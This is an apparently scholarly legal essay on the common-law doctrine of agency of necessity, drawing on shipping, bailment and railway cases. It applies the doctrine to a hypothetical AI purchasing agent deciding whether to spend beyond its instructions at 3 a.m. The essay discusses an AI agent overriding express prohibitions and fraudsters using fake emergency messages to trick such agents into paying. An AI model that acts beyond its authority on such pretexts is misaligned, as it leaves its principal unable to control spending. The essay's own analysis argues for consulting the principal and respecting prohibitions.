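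The Indian Act gives the example of an owner who sends provisions to an agent in Calcutta with directions to forward them immediately to Cuttack. The agent may sell them in Calcutta if they would spoil on the way. *Extent Of Agent's Authority*, part of an old treatise on contracts, describes a factor (an agent who sells goods in its possession) who is ordered to sell at a particular price but may still sell perishable goods for less if that is the only way to prevent a greater loss. An order to sell at £10 is close to a prohibition, since it normally means "do not accept less". In both examples, though, the owner had assumed that the goods would stay sound, and following the instruction to the letter would have defeated its purpose.

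The instruction "Never spend on anything but carriage" is a harder case if hiring a recovery firm does not count as carriage. The company may have meant the rule to cover emergencies, as the word "never" seems to suggest. Or the person who wrote it may have been thinking of office supplies and software subscriptions, and not of £9,000 of fruit stuck in snow. Section 47 applies only if the authorization makes no provision for the situation, so the result depends on which reading is right. Under the German and Swiss rules, a flat ban is evidence that the principal would not approve, although other evidence might outweigh it.

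California's code comes closest to a direct answer. Section 2318 of the Civil Code gives every agent the authority defined in the code "unless specially deprived thereof by his principal". The power to disobey is part of that authority, so a company can presumably take it away. An ordinary instruction cannot remove the power, because then it would never have any effect. The company would need to exclude the power itself, for example by writing "keep to this limit even in an emergency when you cannot reach us". On this reading, the carriage rule alone would not stop a Californian agent from saving the fruit. Even a company that excluded the power might have to pay the recovery firm, since § 2318 preserves the agent's apparent authority toward people who have no notice of the restriction.

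The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Barnes v. Blue Plate Foods, Inc.* (1936) supports the opposite view. A truck driver had run over a four-year-old boy, taken him to hospital and said that his employer would pay. The surgeon won payment of his $259 bill, partly because a man who appeared to be a company official later confirmed the request. But the court also said that the emergency itself had authorised the driver to bind his employer for immediate treatment. It quoted the American treatise writer Floyd Mechem, who thought that a principal should ordinarily decide what to do in an emergency that the original authorisation did not cover, and that the principal "may prefer that nothing shall be done".

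Mechem allowed courts to imply authority when the agent could not reach the principal and had to act to protect the principal's interests. On this reasoning, a court has no reason to imply authority if the principal has already decided that the agent should do nothing, so a prohibition would bind the agent whenever the principal made it with emergencies in mind. The court in *Barnes* did not have to decide this point, since nothing in its opinion suggests that the employer had forbidden such promises.

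An AI agent will often be unable to tell from the words alone whether its principal did. The likely purpose of the rule can help. One obvious reason to restrict an AI agent to carriage is to prevent fraud, and a fraudster might send an urgent message at 3 a.m. asking for £600 in advance. If the company adopted the rule to stop such payments, the emergency is no reason to relax it. If AI agents set prohibitions aside whenever a message described an emergency, anyone able to write a convincing message could get around the prohibitions.

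The better default is to treat an express prohibition as covering emergencies unless its purpose plainly does not extend to the case. Some companies will then lose fruit that they would gladly have paid to save, but a company can avoid that loss by adding a line that allows, say, up to £1,000 to protect its own goods in transit. It has no equally simple protection against an agent that reads exceptions into an absolute prohibition. McGarvie J's carrier, who finds the factory on fire, can be sure that nobody wants the goods left on the loading platform, but the AI agent can rarely be so sure about an unexpected request for money.

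A ban on spending on anything but carriage makes it harder to justify helping the ill driver than saving the fruit. The agent could defend spending £600 on the fruit because it was protecting £9,000 for the company. To defend paying to help the driver, it would have to show that the company would have approved, but the company's only recorded view is that the agent should "never" spend money this way.

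## The condition that the principal cannot be consulted

An agent that wants to depart from its instructions can often ask permission first. At common law, there is usually no agency of necessity if the agent could have asked in time, because an agent may decide for itself only when nobody entitled to decide is available.

Lord Kingsdown explained the reason for this condition in *The Hamburg* (1863), which the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *The Choko Star*. A lender held a bottomry bond that pledged a ship's cargo as well as the ship, and tried to enforce it against the cargo's owners. The Privy Council refused to enforce it against them because the ship's master had had a reasonable opportunity to contact them and get directions. In an emergency, Lord Kingsdown said, something must be done and nobody present has authority to say what. The law then presumes that the master may give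 directions because the owners "have no means of expressing their wishes". If the owners can give their own orders, the master does not become their agent by necessity.

On this reasoning, a master never acquires the power to bind the cargo owner if he could have asked the owner first and did not, even if the terms of his contract were good. Sir Robert Phillimore reached the same result in *The Onward* (1873), holding another bottomry bond invalid against the cargo because the master had not first communicated with its owners. He called the master the "appointed agent" of the shipowner and the "involuntary agent" of the cargo owner.

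### Whether an answer could come in time

The rule does not require communication to be impossible. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), the Privy Council accepted that a master need not always contact the owner before pledging cargo, but he must at least try if it is rational to expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. Given the distance between Sweden and England and how long the repairs had taken, the judges concluded that the master should have consulted the owners and had no right to pledge their goods.

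Lord Kingsdown adopted this test in *The Hamburg* and illustrated it with two extremes. At one extreme, the whole cargo belongs to one person, whom the master knows and who lives in the same country as the port or near it. Communication is reliable and fast, the delay would be short, the goods will keep, and the loan is so large that the cargo will certainly be needed to repay it. The master must then consult the owner. At the other extreme, all these facts are reversed and he need not. Cases in between depend on their circumstances.

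The size of the loan matters because a lender on bottomry was repaid first from the ship and the money it earned for the voyage. A small loan might be repaid without drawing on the cargo, but a large one would cost the cargo's owner money, so the owner had more reason to want to be consulted.

The test is whether the principal's reply could arrive in time. A ship's master who can post a letter today still meets the condition if the fruit will rot before the reply arrives. But he cannot rely on the slowness of the post if his ship will be under repair for two months anyway and a reply could reach him in that time.

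### An omnibus and a load of tomatoes

English judges applied the condition strictly on land. In *Gwilliam v Twist* (1895), a police inspector thought an omnibus driver was drunk and ordered him to stop driving. The driver and conductor let a bystander drive the omnibus back to the owners' yard, about a quarter of a mile away, and his careless driving injured the plaintiff. The owners would have been liable if the driver and conductor had had authority to appoint a substitute. The appeal judges held that they had no such authority because there was no necessity, as they could have contacted the owners.

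In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), the railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London's Covent Garden market. Bad weather delayed the ship, and then a strike delayed the unloading at Weymouth for two days. Some of the tomatoes had gone bad by then, and the company sold them all locally because it thought they would not reach London in a saleable state. It did not contact the owner, although it could have, and the court held it liable for damages.

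The company may have been right about the tomatoes, but the decision to sell them was still the owner's. He might have sent a lorry or known of a better buyer nearby. An owner who hears of an emergency can provide information as well as permission, and an agent acting alone cannot know what information it has missed.

### A hundred owners in wartime

In *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a High Court of Australia case, the cargo had too many owners to consult. The *Mangola* left Sydney in December 1941 with flour and other goods for Singapore, shipped by about a hundred consignors. The navy diverted it to Batavia, now Jakarta, where it arrived on 8 February 1942. Singapore fell a week later. Japanese aircraft bombed Batavia, and the master could not find workers to unload the ship. The authorities had forbidden him to use the ship's wireless,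 and a naval officer wrongly told him that the cable service would not accept private messages. On 21 February he went to meet a convoy, found no other ships there, and sailed for Australia. The shipping company then charged the flour's owner £795 for the voyage from Batavia to Fremantle, arguing that the master had been the owner's agent of necessity.

The flour's owner objected that nobody had consulted it. The master replied that there was no time to cable Sydney and get the views of more than a hundred shippers. Even if they had all agreed, he could not have picked their separate cargoes out of the ship. Dixon J accepted that messages could have reached Sydney and replies could have come back, but he thought it would not have been sensible to seek instructions from a hundred people while the military situation was getting worse and the navy largely controlled what the ship could do. Latham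 CJ added that the owners might have given conflicting instructions, or none, and that this could not leave a master "legally paralysed".

The company still lost. The majority held that the voyage had saved the ship and its cargo together, and that the company had incurred no expense specifically for the flour. The claim therefore did not fail because the company had not consulted the owners. Latham CJ would have allowed the company's appeal.

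The company had also litigated over other cargo from the same voyage, in *Barker v Burns Philp* (1944). There, Jordan CJ of the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that a more diligent master could have obtained instructions. After hearing fuller evidence in the flour case, he thought it ludicrous to suggest that the master should have waited for them. Someone who relies on agency of necessity therefore needs a good record of how they tried to get instructions and what prevented them from doing so.

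Once the ship was in a safe port at Fremantle, the emergency no longer justified the master in deciding for the consignors. The ship went on to Sydney, but the company claimed nothing for that part of the voyage. Dixon J explained that the company did not expect such a claim to succeed, because it had not consulted the consignors before the ship left Fremantle.

### *The Choko Star*

The *Choko Star* ran aground in the Parana River in Argentina on 27 May 1986, carrying soya beans and sunflower seeds from Rosario to Italy. The master could not refloat it. According to a firm of professional salvors, a representative of the shipowners agreed on 29 May that the firm would salvage the ship if it was still aground when the firm's officer arrived. The next day the master signed the standard Lloyd's salvage agreement, which stated that he was signing for the cargo owners as well as the shipowners.

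The salvors succeeded. The cargo owners took part in an arbitration under protest, paid the award, and asked a court to declare that the agreement had never bound them. They conceded that they would have owed salvage under general maritime law if the master had accepted the salvors' help without agreeing special terms, but denied that he could make a contract for them. In a separate action against the shipowners, they complained that he should have used local tugs or salvors. The firm he chose was European, had no men or equipment in Argentina, and had little experience of the river.

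Sheen J decided for the salvors. According to *Salvaging the Law of Agency*, he reasoned that everyone knew a voyage might require salvage, that cargo owners would then have to pay their share, and that it was for the master to judge when the ship needed help. He concluded that a master who could engage salvors on reasonable terms for the ship must be able to make the same contract for the cargo. On appeal, the salvors argued that this authority let the master sign for the cargo owners without consulting them, even if their representative was aboard and available.

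The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Slade LJ said the master's authority to act for his own employer did not imply authority to act for somebody else. Any wider power would have to be an implied term of the contract of carriage. Parker LJ tested that idea by imagining two cargo owners whom the master could easily have contacted, and who both knew of experienced local salvors who would have done the work on especially good terms. Neither owner would have agreed in advance that the master need not ask them. The actual cargo owners would therefore be bound only if there had been a true agency of necessity. The court did not decide whether there had been one. Sheen J had tried the legal questions without evidence, so nobody had established whether the master could have reached the cargo owners in the three days before he signed.

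The salvors had a serious practical objection. If they could not rely on the master's signature, they would have to find out whether he had tried to contact the cargo owners, and that uncertainty might make them hesitate while a ship was in danger. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, finds the same difficulty throughout the doctrine. A third party cannot see what steps the agent took to get instructions and cannot rely on the agent's own word that it has authority, so the doctrine does not provide the immediate certainty it was supposed to give.

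Parker LJ thought the objection weaker than it looked, because in many salvage cases the master has no time to contact the cargo owners or does not know who they are, and the contract will bind them even though they were not consulted. This offers salvors as a group some reassurance, but it is less useful to a salvor alongside a stranded ship who has to decide whether this is one of those cases.

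### Article 6 of the Salvage Convention

Parker and Slade LJJ acknowledged that a wider rule might be better, and pointed to article 6 of the International Convention on Salvage 1989, but they declined to introduce one. The United Kingdom later enacted the convention, which is now part of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995. Under article 6, the master has authority to make salvage contracts for the shipowner, and either the master or the shipowner has authority to make them for the owners of property on board, so a salvor no longer has to ask whether anyone tried to reach the cargo owners.

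The convention replaces a check before the contract is made with one afterwards. Under article 7, a court may annul or modify a contract if someone agreed to unfair terms under undue influence or the influence of danger, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the services. Salvage law also limits what a cargo owner can lose. Salvors ordinarily earn a reward only if they save something, and the reward cannot exceed the value of what they save.

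These protections make it reasonable to let a master sign without asking. They do not apply to most other emergency spending. A company that pays a recovery firm £600 in advance may lose both the £600 and the fruit. Article 6 also covers only salvage, so it gives a master no power to sell perishable goods or store them at the owner's expense. The common-law condition still applies to those contracts.

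### What better communications have changed

Dixon J observed in 1947 that masters had fewer and fewer occasions to use this authority as communications improved. Vollans argues that mobile phones and email have not eliminated those occasions, and that the main obstacle to using the doctrine today is the courts' narrow idea of what counts as necessary.

Technology has nearly eliminated the time a message takes to travel, which was the main difficulty for a master writing home from a distant port. It has done much less to shorten the time people take to notice a message, understand it and decide. It also does not solve the problem of the *Mangola*, because a master who can email a hundred owners at once may still receive forty different answers and no reply from the other sixty.

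The doctrine has therefore narrowed most at Lord Kingsdown's first extreme, where there is one known owner and a fast, reliable way to consult them. A company whose AI agent can message its manager is very close to that extreme. Vollans may be right about commercial cases generally, but for an AI agent with a single principal, the duty to consult is likely to be a serious obstacle of its own.

Modern communications also help third parties a little. A recovery firm that doubts an agent's authority can telephone the company directly. If nobody answers, the firm has its own evidence that the company was hard to reach.

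### Instant messages and slow replies

An AI agent can send a message at any moment and complete a purchase seconds later, while its principal may be asleep. Whether the agent then has emergency authority depends on which of four situations it is in: the principal cannot be reached, can be reached only after it is too late to act, has been reached but has not replied, or could be reached but has not been asked.

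Principals are now rarely as unreachable as they were in the old cases. A network failure might cut off an AI agent completely, but a principal isn't unreachable just because one call goes unanswered. Lord Kingsdown's reasoning depends on nobody with authority being available to decide, and a company usually has more than one person who can. If the AI agent in the case of the stranded fruit had a director's number, or a night line for the warehouse, it should have tried those as well as the manager.

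More often the principal will be reachable, but not in time. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1909) described a case in which berries had deteriorated during a long delay in transit and another day might have made them worthless. The whole lot might have been lost if the agent had held them until the carrier could summon or contact a general officer. The carrier had given its agent authority in advance to dispose of goods, so the agent needed no emergency power, but the reasoning about time fits *The Hamburg* well.

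An AI agent should measure the time available by how long the goods will last, not by how quickly it can act. If the fruit will keep until 9 a.m. and the manager starts work at 7, the agent should wait, even though four hours is a long time for software. It should also be somewhat wary of a deadline set by a seller. A recovery firm that demands an answer within five minutes may have another job to go to, or may just want to close the sale. The agent's own delay also matters. If it learned of the snow at 10 p.m., when the manager was still awake, and first wrote to her at 3 a.m., it can hardly rely on her being asleep. The judges in *The Bonaparte* considered the whole period of the repairs, and a court could do the same here.

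Silence is harder to interpret. In *The Winson*, an owner's silence was enough for a bailee seeking its storage expenses, but Lord Diplock left open a stricter rule for contracts made in the owner's name. The second condition in *The Choko Star* is that the master cannot reasonably communicate with the owners "or" obtain their instructions, so the condition may be met when a principal has received a message but not answered it. If a message is unread at 3 a.m., the problem is that the answer will come too late. If the manager has opened the message and not replied, she may be looking for the recovery firm's reviews, or she may have decided to give up the fruit. The agent should ask again and wait as long as it can without losing the fruit. If she still hasn't answered by then, it has an argument for acting, though a weaker one than if she had never seen the message.

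The agent cannot get around this by writing "I will pay unless you object within five minutes", because her failure to object is not consent unless the company has agreed to work that way. A company can give the agent written authority in advance, but leaving it to run overnight does not give it that authority.

An agent that could have reached its principal but did not ask normally has no emergency authority, however sensible the purchase. The railway company in *Springer* was in this position. An AI agent could easily end up there too, because it can predict what its manager would say and may see no point in asking. The master of the *Mangola* was excused because he could not get a useful answer in time, not because he was confident of what it would be. An agent need not ask if its instructions already cover the purchase, but then it is using its ordinary authority.

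An AI agent should send a message even when it expects no reply in time, because doing so takes almost no effort. Lord Kingsdown required the master "at least to make the attempt", and a message gives the manager a chance to wake up and stop the payment. The agent should also ask again as circumstances change. If it pays to free the fruit at 3 a.m. and a cold store offers space for another £400 at 8 a.m., the situation is like that at Fremantle, and the agent needs an answer before it spends more.

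The ill driver's case is just as urgent, because an answer at 7 a.m. would be too late to help him. An AI agent that has tried to reach everyone at the company could show that it could not consult its principal in time. But Lord Kingsdown let the master decide because the absent owner's goods needed a decision, and in the driver's case none of the company's property needs one.

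## The conditions of necessity, reasonableness and good faith

An agent that has tried and failed to reach its principal must still meet three conditions. The principal's property must be in danger of a loss that the agent's act could prevent (necessity). The act must be what a prudent owner would choose on the facts known at the time (reasonableness). The agent must also be acting to serve the principal (good faith).

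Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two are met. If the road will reopen in an hour and the company's fruit will keep until then, paying the recovery firm £600 is unnecessary. If the fruit is at risk but an equally good firm nearby charges £200, paying £600 is unreasonable. An agent that picks a firm in return for a secret commission lacks good faith, even if the fruit needed rescuing and the price was fair. In *Fitz v. The Amelie*, the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts held that neither necessity nor good faith alone justifies a master's sale of a ship, and the Supreme Court agreed on appeal.

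### Danger and inconvenience

In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), a Romanian buyer had paid most of the price of some furs held by a London firm when the German occupation of Romania cut him off. He meant to collect them after the war. Towards the end of the war, the firm sold them locally, and when he asked for them it pleaded agency of necessity. According to LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* (2021), McCardie J rejected the plea because the buyer was willing to wait and the stored furs were rising in value. The firm therefore had no need to sell before he returned, even though it could not consult him.

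*Sachs v Miklos* (1948) involved a more sympathetic seller. According to Lister's *Bailees — Power of Sale — Liens*, Miklos agreed in 1940 to store Sachs's furniture in her house free of charge, and by 1943 she needed the room. She got an address from his bank manager, wrote twice and tried to telephone. Her letters came back, so she sent the furniture to auctioneers, who sold it for £15. Sachs reappeared in 1946 and sued. The court held both Miklos and the auctioneers liable, because there was no emergency and furniture does not perish. In *Munro v Willmott* (1949), the owner of a yard was likewise held liable for selling a car that somebody had left there for years.

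Miklos and the yard owner were solving real problems of their own, not the owners' problems. The furniture was as safe in Miklos's house in 1943 as it had been in 1940. The Law Reform Commission of Western Australia's *The Disposal of Uncollected Goods* cites both cases for the rule that a bailee disposes of goods at its own risk, even if it cannot find the owner and the owner seems to have lost interest.

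Parliament dealt with the inconvenience by statute. A speaker in the House of Lords explained that boot repairers, jewellers and even dentists were holding uncollected goods they could not safely get rid of (Hansard, 1952). Today section 12 of the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977 lets bailees sell goods in some cases where they cannot trace the owner. It does not apply to bailments made before 1978, which caused difficulty for a bank with 14 safe deposit boxes that it and its predecessors had held for between 44 and 122 years. In *Crédit Agricole Corporate and Investment Bank v Persons with an Immediate Right to Possess Goods* (2025), Richard Smith J cited *Sachs* and agreed that the common law gives no general right to dispose of uncollected goods. The barrister Matthew Hoyle reports that the judge ordered a sale of the later deposits and declared that an implied contract term protected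 the bank from claims over the older ones.

Where property is in danger, the courts require less than some of their language suggests. Older writers said a master could sell a ship only in "extreme" or "overwhelming" necessity. Betts, in *The Lucinda Snow*, called these words "exceedingly indefinite" and noted that, read literally, they would let a master sell only fragments of a ship. He preferred the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Sarah Ann* (1839), which requires that the ship be in actual peril and that competent people think she probably cannot be saved from it.

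### McCardie J, Scrutton LJ and the growth of the doctrine

In *Prager*, McCardie J argued that agency of necessity should not be confined to ships' masters and the few other cases earlier judges had recognised. In a passage Vollans quotes, he said the common law must deal with novel circumstances or lose its value, and that an "expanding society demands an expanding common law". The sellers lost anyway, so he did not need to decide how far the doctrine could extend.

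Scrutton LJ responded to McCardie J's expansion of the doctrine in the Court of Appeal in *Jebara v. Imperial Ottoman Bank* (1927). Jebara had bought goods in England for principals abroad and drawn bills on them in sterling. War cut off commercial communication, and the bank's foreign branch released the goods in return for piastres. Scrutton LJ thought the expansion was easiest to accept where an existing agent faced an unforeseen event that the contract did not cover. He found it much harder to extend the doctrine to someone who merely finds perishable goods or a stray animal, and harder still where war had made the original agency illegal.

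Scrutton LJ's caution has had more influence on results. In 1952 another English judge, Vaisey J, still called agency of necessity a "strange notion". But Scrutton LJ and McCardie J were closer than their language suggests, since McCardie J would have extended the doctrine to new kinds of agent only under strict conditions. An AI agent already in charge of a company's deliveries would be on the easier side of Scrutton LJ's line if it acted to save the company's fruit.

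### What a prudent owner would do

In *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872), Sir Montague Smith said for the Privy Council that a course is necessary "in a mercantile sense" if a wise and prudent man would judge it "apparently the best" for the people he is acting for. Necessity and reasonableness therefore overlap, and judges often treat them together. They are still worth separating, because an agent may respond badly when goods are in great danger.

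An agent must first look for a better alternative. In *The Bridgewater* (1878), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a schooner carrying 36,000 bushels of wheat ran aground near the Straits of Mackinac, and her master sold much of it to people who came alongside in boats. Judge Brown held that a master who can store cargo or move it to another vessel must do so, and that he may sell it only if a prudent owner on the spot would have had no other choice. Brown thought a competent master would have known that lighters (boats used to unload ships) were available nearby, but this one had made no effort to find them for two days.

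Storage also lets the owner reverse the agent's decision. If a cold store will take the fruit overnight for £80, the manager can decide in the morning whether to sell it, but she can't undo a roadside sale.

Authorities differ on whether the agent's course must be the only reasonable one. *Types of Agency*, a guide from the Irish site legalguide.ie, requires it to be the only reasonable and prudent course. *The Choko Star* required only that the particular contract be reasonable. If two equally good recovery firms charge £600 and £610, hiring either would be reasonable, so neither choice would meet the stricter test. The stricter wording makes more sense as a warning against taking a drastic step when a mild one would do.

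A bargain can be bad even when the necessity is overwhelming. *The Bridgewater* relied on an earlier U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Post v. Jones*, about a whaling ship that ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait with an almost full cargo of oil. Her master held an auction, but the only possible buyers came from two other whaling ships. Justice Grier accepted that the necessity might be "imperative", but he refused to uphold a sale with no market and no competition, in which the master had to take whatever the buyers offered. He also rejected the argument that a low price was better than a total loss, because that argument would justify every sale to a rescuer. The buyers could still claim salvage, but a rescuer on land may get nothing if a court strikes down a hard bargain.

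### Whose interests the agent served

The London firm in *Prager* also failed on good faith, because it sold the furs for its own advantage while their value was rising.

The master of the *Bridgewater* behaved far worse. He sold wheat to one buyer, Dingman, for slightly under 10 cents a bushel when it would have sold for 50 or 60 cents within 25 miles. He asked another buyer to help him falsify the price so that both could keep some of the money. He then swore that about 25,000 bushels had gone overboard, kept the $1,800 to $2,000 he had received, and disappeared.

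Lister notes that a bailee may sell goods only in the owner's best interests, not its own, so it cannot justify a sale by wanting the space back. But an agent does not lose its authority merely because it also benefits. The master who sold the *Lucinda Snow* owned half the ship, and in *The Gratitudine* the loan secured on the cargo paid for repairs to the shipowner's vessel. In both cases the agent's interests aligned with those of the other people affected. An agent fails the good faith condition when it gains at the owner's expense, or acts when the owner does not need it to.

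A master's dishonesty in one matter does not always invalidate an honest act in another. In *The Amelie* (1867), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a master's sale of the ship although he also sold part of the cargo for $2,441 and never accounted for the money. Judge Brown was less willing to separate a master's acts. He quoted Joseph Story's remark that a master's later conduct should not prejudice innocent buyers, but that it is impossible "wholly to disentangle" what he did before from what he did after.

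An AI agent cannot enrich itself, but the business that supplies it might take a commission from recovery firms. If that commission influenced the agent's choice at 3 a.m., the company would have good reason to say that the agent was not working for it.

### When the authority ends

Emergency authority ends when the emergency does, and the cases give no more exact rule. In practice, each act must meet the conditions separately. The weather around the *Bridgewater* began to improve on Wednesday and a tug reached her on Thursday morning, but her master was still selling wheat on Friday. Even if he could have justified a sale during the storm, he would have needed a new justification for selling on Friday.

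In the *Amelie*, the master made the same reassessment properly. Lightning and heavy seas had damaged the ship on a voyage to Boston, and she put into Port-au-Prince. A first survey found damage to the outside of the hull, and a second recommended repairs that would get her to Boston. Workmen then opened up one side and found broken timbers. The master sold the ship only after a third survey advised that repairs would cost more than she would be worth once repaired.

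A master's power to sell a ship also does not include the power to spend the proceeds. The Supreme Court held that the money takes the place of the ship, so the master holds the money for the people who had an interest in it.

A contract made during an emergency presumably remains binding afterwards, since the agent had authority when it made the contract. If the road reopens ten minutes after the AI agent hires the recovery firm, the company still owes the agreed price. But the agent should cancel if it can do so cheaply, and it cannot use the earlier danger to justify buying anything more.

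### Who must prove the conditions, and who pays

Anyone who relies on the authority generally has to prove that it existed. In *The Henry* (1834), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York required the buyer of a ship to prove, against the ship's former owner, that the master's sale was both honest and necessary. The Supreme Court gave a reason in *The Amelie*, which was that a buyer on the spot can find out whether the ship needed to be sold, while the owner, on the other side of the ocean, could not.

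A buyer can prove some points by circumstantial evidence. The master of the *Lucinda Snow* died at Veracruz soon after the sale, so nobody could question him about his motives. Betts would have liked better evidence of the master's efforts to get help, but he accepted the surrounding circumstances as enough.

If the proof fails, the seller is liable in conversion, which means dealing with somebody else's property as if one had the right to. An honest belief in that right is ordinarily no defence, and the auctioneers in *Sachs* were liable along with Miklos. Damages usually reflect what the goods were worth, so a seller who got a poor price must make up the difference. The seller may receive some credit for useful work, as in *Munro*, where the court deducted what the yard owner had spent on making the car fit to sell.

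Buyers can lose too, as Dingman did when he had to give up the wheat. Judge Brown allowed him his expenses and reasonable pay for bringing it ashore, but not the $630 he had paid the master, because the master had no authority to sell the wheat and therefore none to take the money. An agent who hired someone in the owner's name without authority faces a claim for breach of warranty of authority.

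### Honest mistakes and false reports

Courts judge an emergency by the facts the agent faced, not by how things turned out. In *Maas v. The Pedee*, a schooner put into Cartagena after disease disabled her crew, and the master found some of her cargo of hides infested with vermin. He consulted the American consul and local merchants, then sold the infested hides at auction. Someone cleaned them, shipped them to New York and sold them for much more. Betts, who also decided this case, held that later results do not settle whether the peril was real, and asked whether a prudent owner "personally present" would have approved the sale on the facts before the master. In *The Lucinda Snow*, the buyer paid $1,750 for a schooner that a storm had driven two or three hundred feet up a beach, and refloated her for about $250. That sale also stood, but Betts added that it would have failed if the master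 had believed he could save the schooner himself.

*The Amelie* goes furthest in judging the master by the evidence he had at the time. The buyer repaired the ship and it reached Boston, so the cargo owner argued that the sale had never been necessary. The court replied that this might show that the surveyors were wrong, but the master had still been right to follow their advice when he had "no evidence before him that it was erroneous". The court also found that the surveyors had been right, so its decision did not depend on this point.

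In all three cases there was a real problem, and any mistake was about how serious it was. Suppose instead that a fraudster tells the AI agent that the company's fruit is stuck in snow, when the lorry is actually travelling normally towards Leeds. The agent believes the message and hires an honest recovery firm, which sends a truck and bills the company £600. None of the three cases settles whether the company must pay.

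The prudent-owner test does not settle the question either. An owner at the scene would see that the lorry was moving and refuse to pay, while one who had only the agent's information might well agree. Betts referred to the facts before the master, which supports judging by the agent's information and so favours the agent. But the test for jettison in *Lawrence v. Minturn* required an actual emergency, and the shipmaster's power arose because valuable goods would otherwise have had no protection, whereas the goods here needed none.

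The rules for existing agents also divide on whether the emergency must be real. Section 47 of the first Restatement lets the agent do what it reasonably believes necessary, but only once an unforeseen situation "arises", which seems to require a real one. Section 2.02 of the third Restatement depends on the agent's reasonable understanding of what the principal wants, so a deceived agent could have actual authority. *Lippmann v. Brown*, a New York case about agents who sold goods against instructions, repeats a rule protecting acts "fairly done" in an honest effort to save perishing property, so the rule does not cover property that was never perishing.

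The law could sensibly treat the parties differently. An agent that made proper checks has not been careless, so there is little reason to make it pay its principal for someone else's lie. A fraudster who also owned the recovery firm should get nothing, since *The Bridgewater* held that a person cannot create a necessity and then profit from it. An honest firm's claim is harder to decide, but it counts in the company's favour that the company did nothing to mislead the firm, and that the firm could have asked for the driver's number before setting out.

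The checks an agent makes before acting matter most. The master of the *Amelie* had three surveys, the last by three ships' captains and two insurance agents who spent half a day examining the ship. An AI agent with one message from an unknown number has nothing comparable, but it may be able to look up the lorry's position and ring the driver within a minute. If it mistakenly pays without doing either, it may have acted honestly but not reasonably.

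## Whose interest counts: spending the principal's money on strangers

Suppose the AI agent confirms where the ill lorry driver is, that he cannot safely wait for the ambulance, and that £600 is a fair price for reaching him. It also tries to contact everyone at the company who could decide. It still doesn't meet the condition of agency of necessity that an agent act in the principal's interests. The master in *The Choko Star* had to act in the interests of the cargo, and the trading company has no cargo in this lorry.

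English judges have kept to that condition. Clarke J restated it in almost the same words in *The Pa Mar* (1999), in a passage that shipinspection.eu reproduces. Lord Diplock, whom the Court of Appeal quoted in *The Choko Star*, said that a master's agency of necessity arises only when salvage is "necessary for the preservation of the cargo". Lord Sumption was narrower still in *The Kos*, where he spoke of acting for the cargo's sole benefit.

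### One person pays and another benefits

The company is £8,400 better off if the AI agent saves the fruit than if the load rots, but £600 worse off if the agent helps the driver.

Several of the doctrine's safeguards depend on the payer and the beneficiary being the same person. A court can presume that an absent owner would agree to the expense, because almost anyone would rather lose £600 than £9,000. It can also tell when an agent has spent too much, because no prudent owner would pay £10,000 to save £9,000 worth of fruit. In the driver's case, there is no financial reason to presume that the company would agree, and there is no obvious limit on the spending. If saving a life justifies spending £600 of the company's money, it is hard to see why it would not justify spending £6,000.

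Jettison comes closest to breaking this pattern, but under general average the owner of the lost goods has a claim against the people who benefited. In the trading company's case, the driver is the only beneficiary, so the company would have no others to claim against.

Some rescues of other people also serve the principal. If the sick man were carrying the company's fruit, sending him help might also save the load, and the AI agent could justify spending the £600 by the value of the fruit. An indirect benefit can be enough, as it was in *The Gratitudine*. The spending is difficult to justify when the company gets nothing from it.

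The closest authority on that case comes from American railway lawsuits. Trains crushed people at night in small towns, and conductors sent for surgeons, who then wanted the railway to pay.

### A surgeon for a brakeman

At one in the morning on 2 July 1881, a railway car at Frankfort, Indiana, crushed the foot of a brakeman named Thomas Coon. The conductor asked McMurray, a local surgeon, to treat him and said the company would pay. Frankfort was many miles from the company's main offices, and nobody senior to the conductor was there. The company disputed the bill, and the trial court awarded McMurray $100. In *Terre Haute & Indianapolis Railroad v. McMurray* (1884), a majority of the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in an opinion by Judge Elliott.

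Elliott accepted that a conductor ordinarily has no authority to hire surgeons. But he reasoned that in an emergency the conductor may be the company's only representative on the spot, and then has whatever power its chief officer would have had there. He said a conductor could, for example, hire a mechanic to mend a broken bolt, pay men to haul timber to an unsafe bridge, or hire a new engineer to move a train out of danger.

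All three examples fit the usual pattern, because the railway pays to get its own train moving or out of danger. Elliott then imagined a locomotive that had overturned onto its engineer. The conductor could surely hire a derrick to lift it off him, but the main beneficiary is now the engineer, so Elliott needed another reason why the railway should pay. He said that somebody must have a duty to save the man's life, and that it was just for the duty to fall on his employer rather than an outsider.

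This step depends on the man's employment, and it counts against the trading company's AI agent. The ill lorry driver works for another firm. On Elliott's reasoning, that firm should send help, and the trading company is the outsider.

Elliott supported the result by comparing the possible errors. Denying conductors this power might let a man die, while granting it could cost the company only money, and "bare pecuniary considerations" mattered little compared with a life. He appealed to the company's interest only as a supporting point, adding that it might not lose even money, because prompt treatment could save a life or a limb and so reduce its losses.

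The railway's lawyer conceded that humanity might require a company to care for its injured workers, but argued that the company should decide when and how. Elliott replied that this would work in ordinary cases, but a man might die while the company was deciding.

He also relied on Judge Cooley of Michigan, whose court had split two to two in 1873 over a surgeon's bill for treating a railway labourer. Cooley observed that someone at a railway must have authority to arrange care for an animal that a train has run over, and he refused to believe that nobody had authority to do the same for one of the company's own workers.

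The power Elliott recognised applied only when the train was out on the road under the conductor's control, no superior was present, and a surgeon was needed immediately. When the railway asked for a rehearing, he repeated in January 1885 that the company's liability began and ended with the emergency. The chief justice dissented because he thought the evidence did not sufficiently show that the conductor had authority.

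The majority's reasoning fits badly with the fact that the station agent at Frankfort knew about the injury and could have telegraphed the company's principal officers, but never did. Elliott said his examples assumed there was no time to communicate with superiors, yet he did not explain why nobody sent a telegram while the surgeon was on his way. An English judge applying the test in *The Hamburg* would have wanted an explanation.

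### Passengers, bystanders and trespassers

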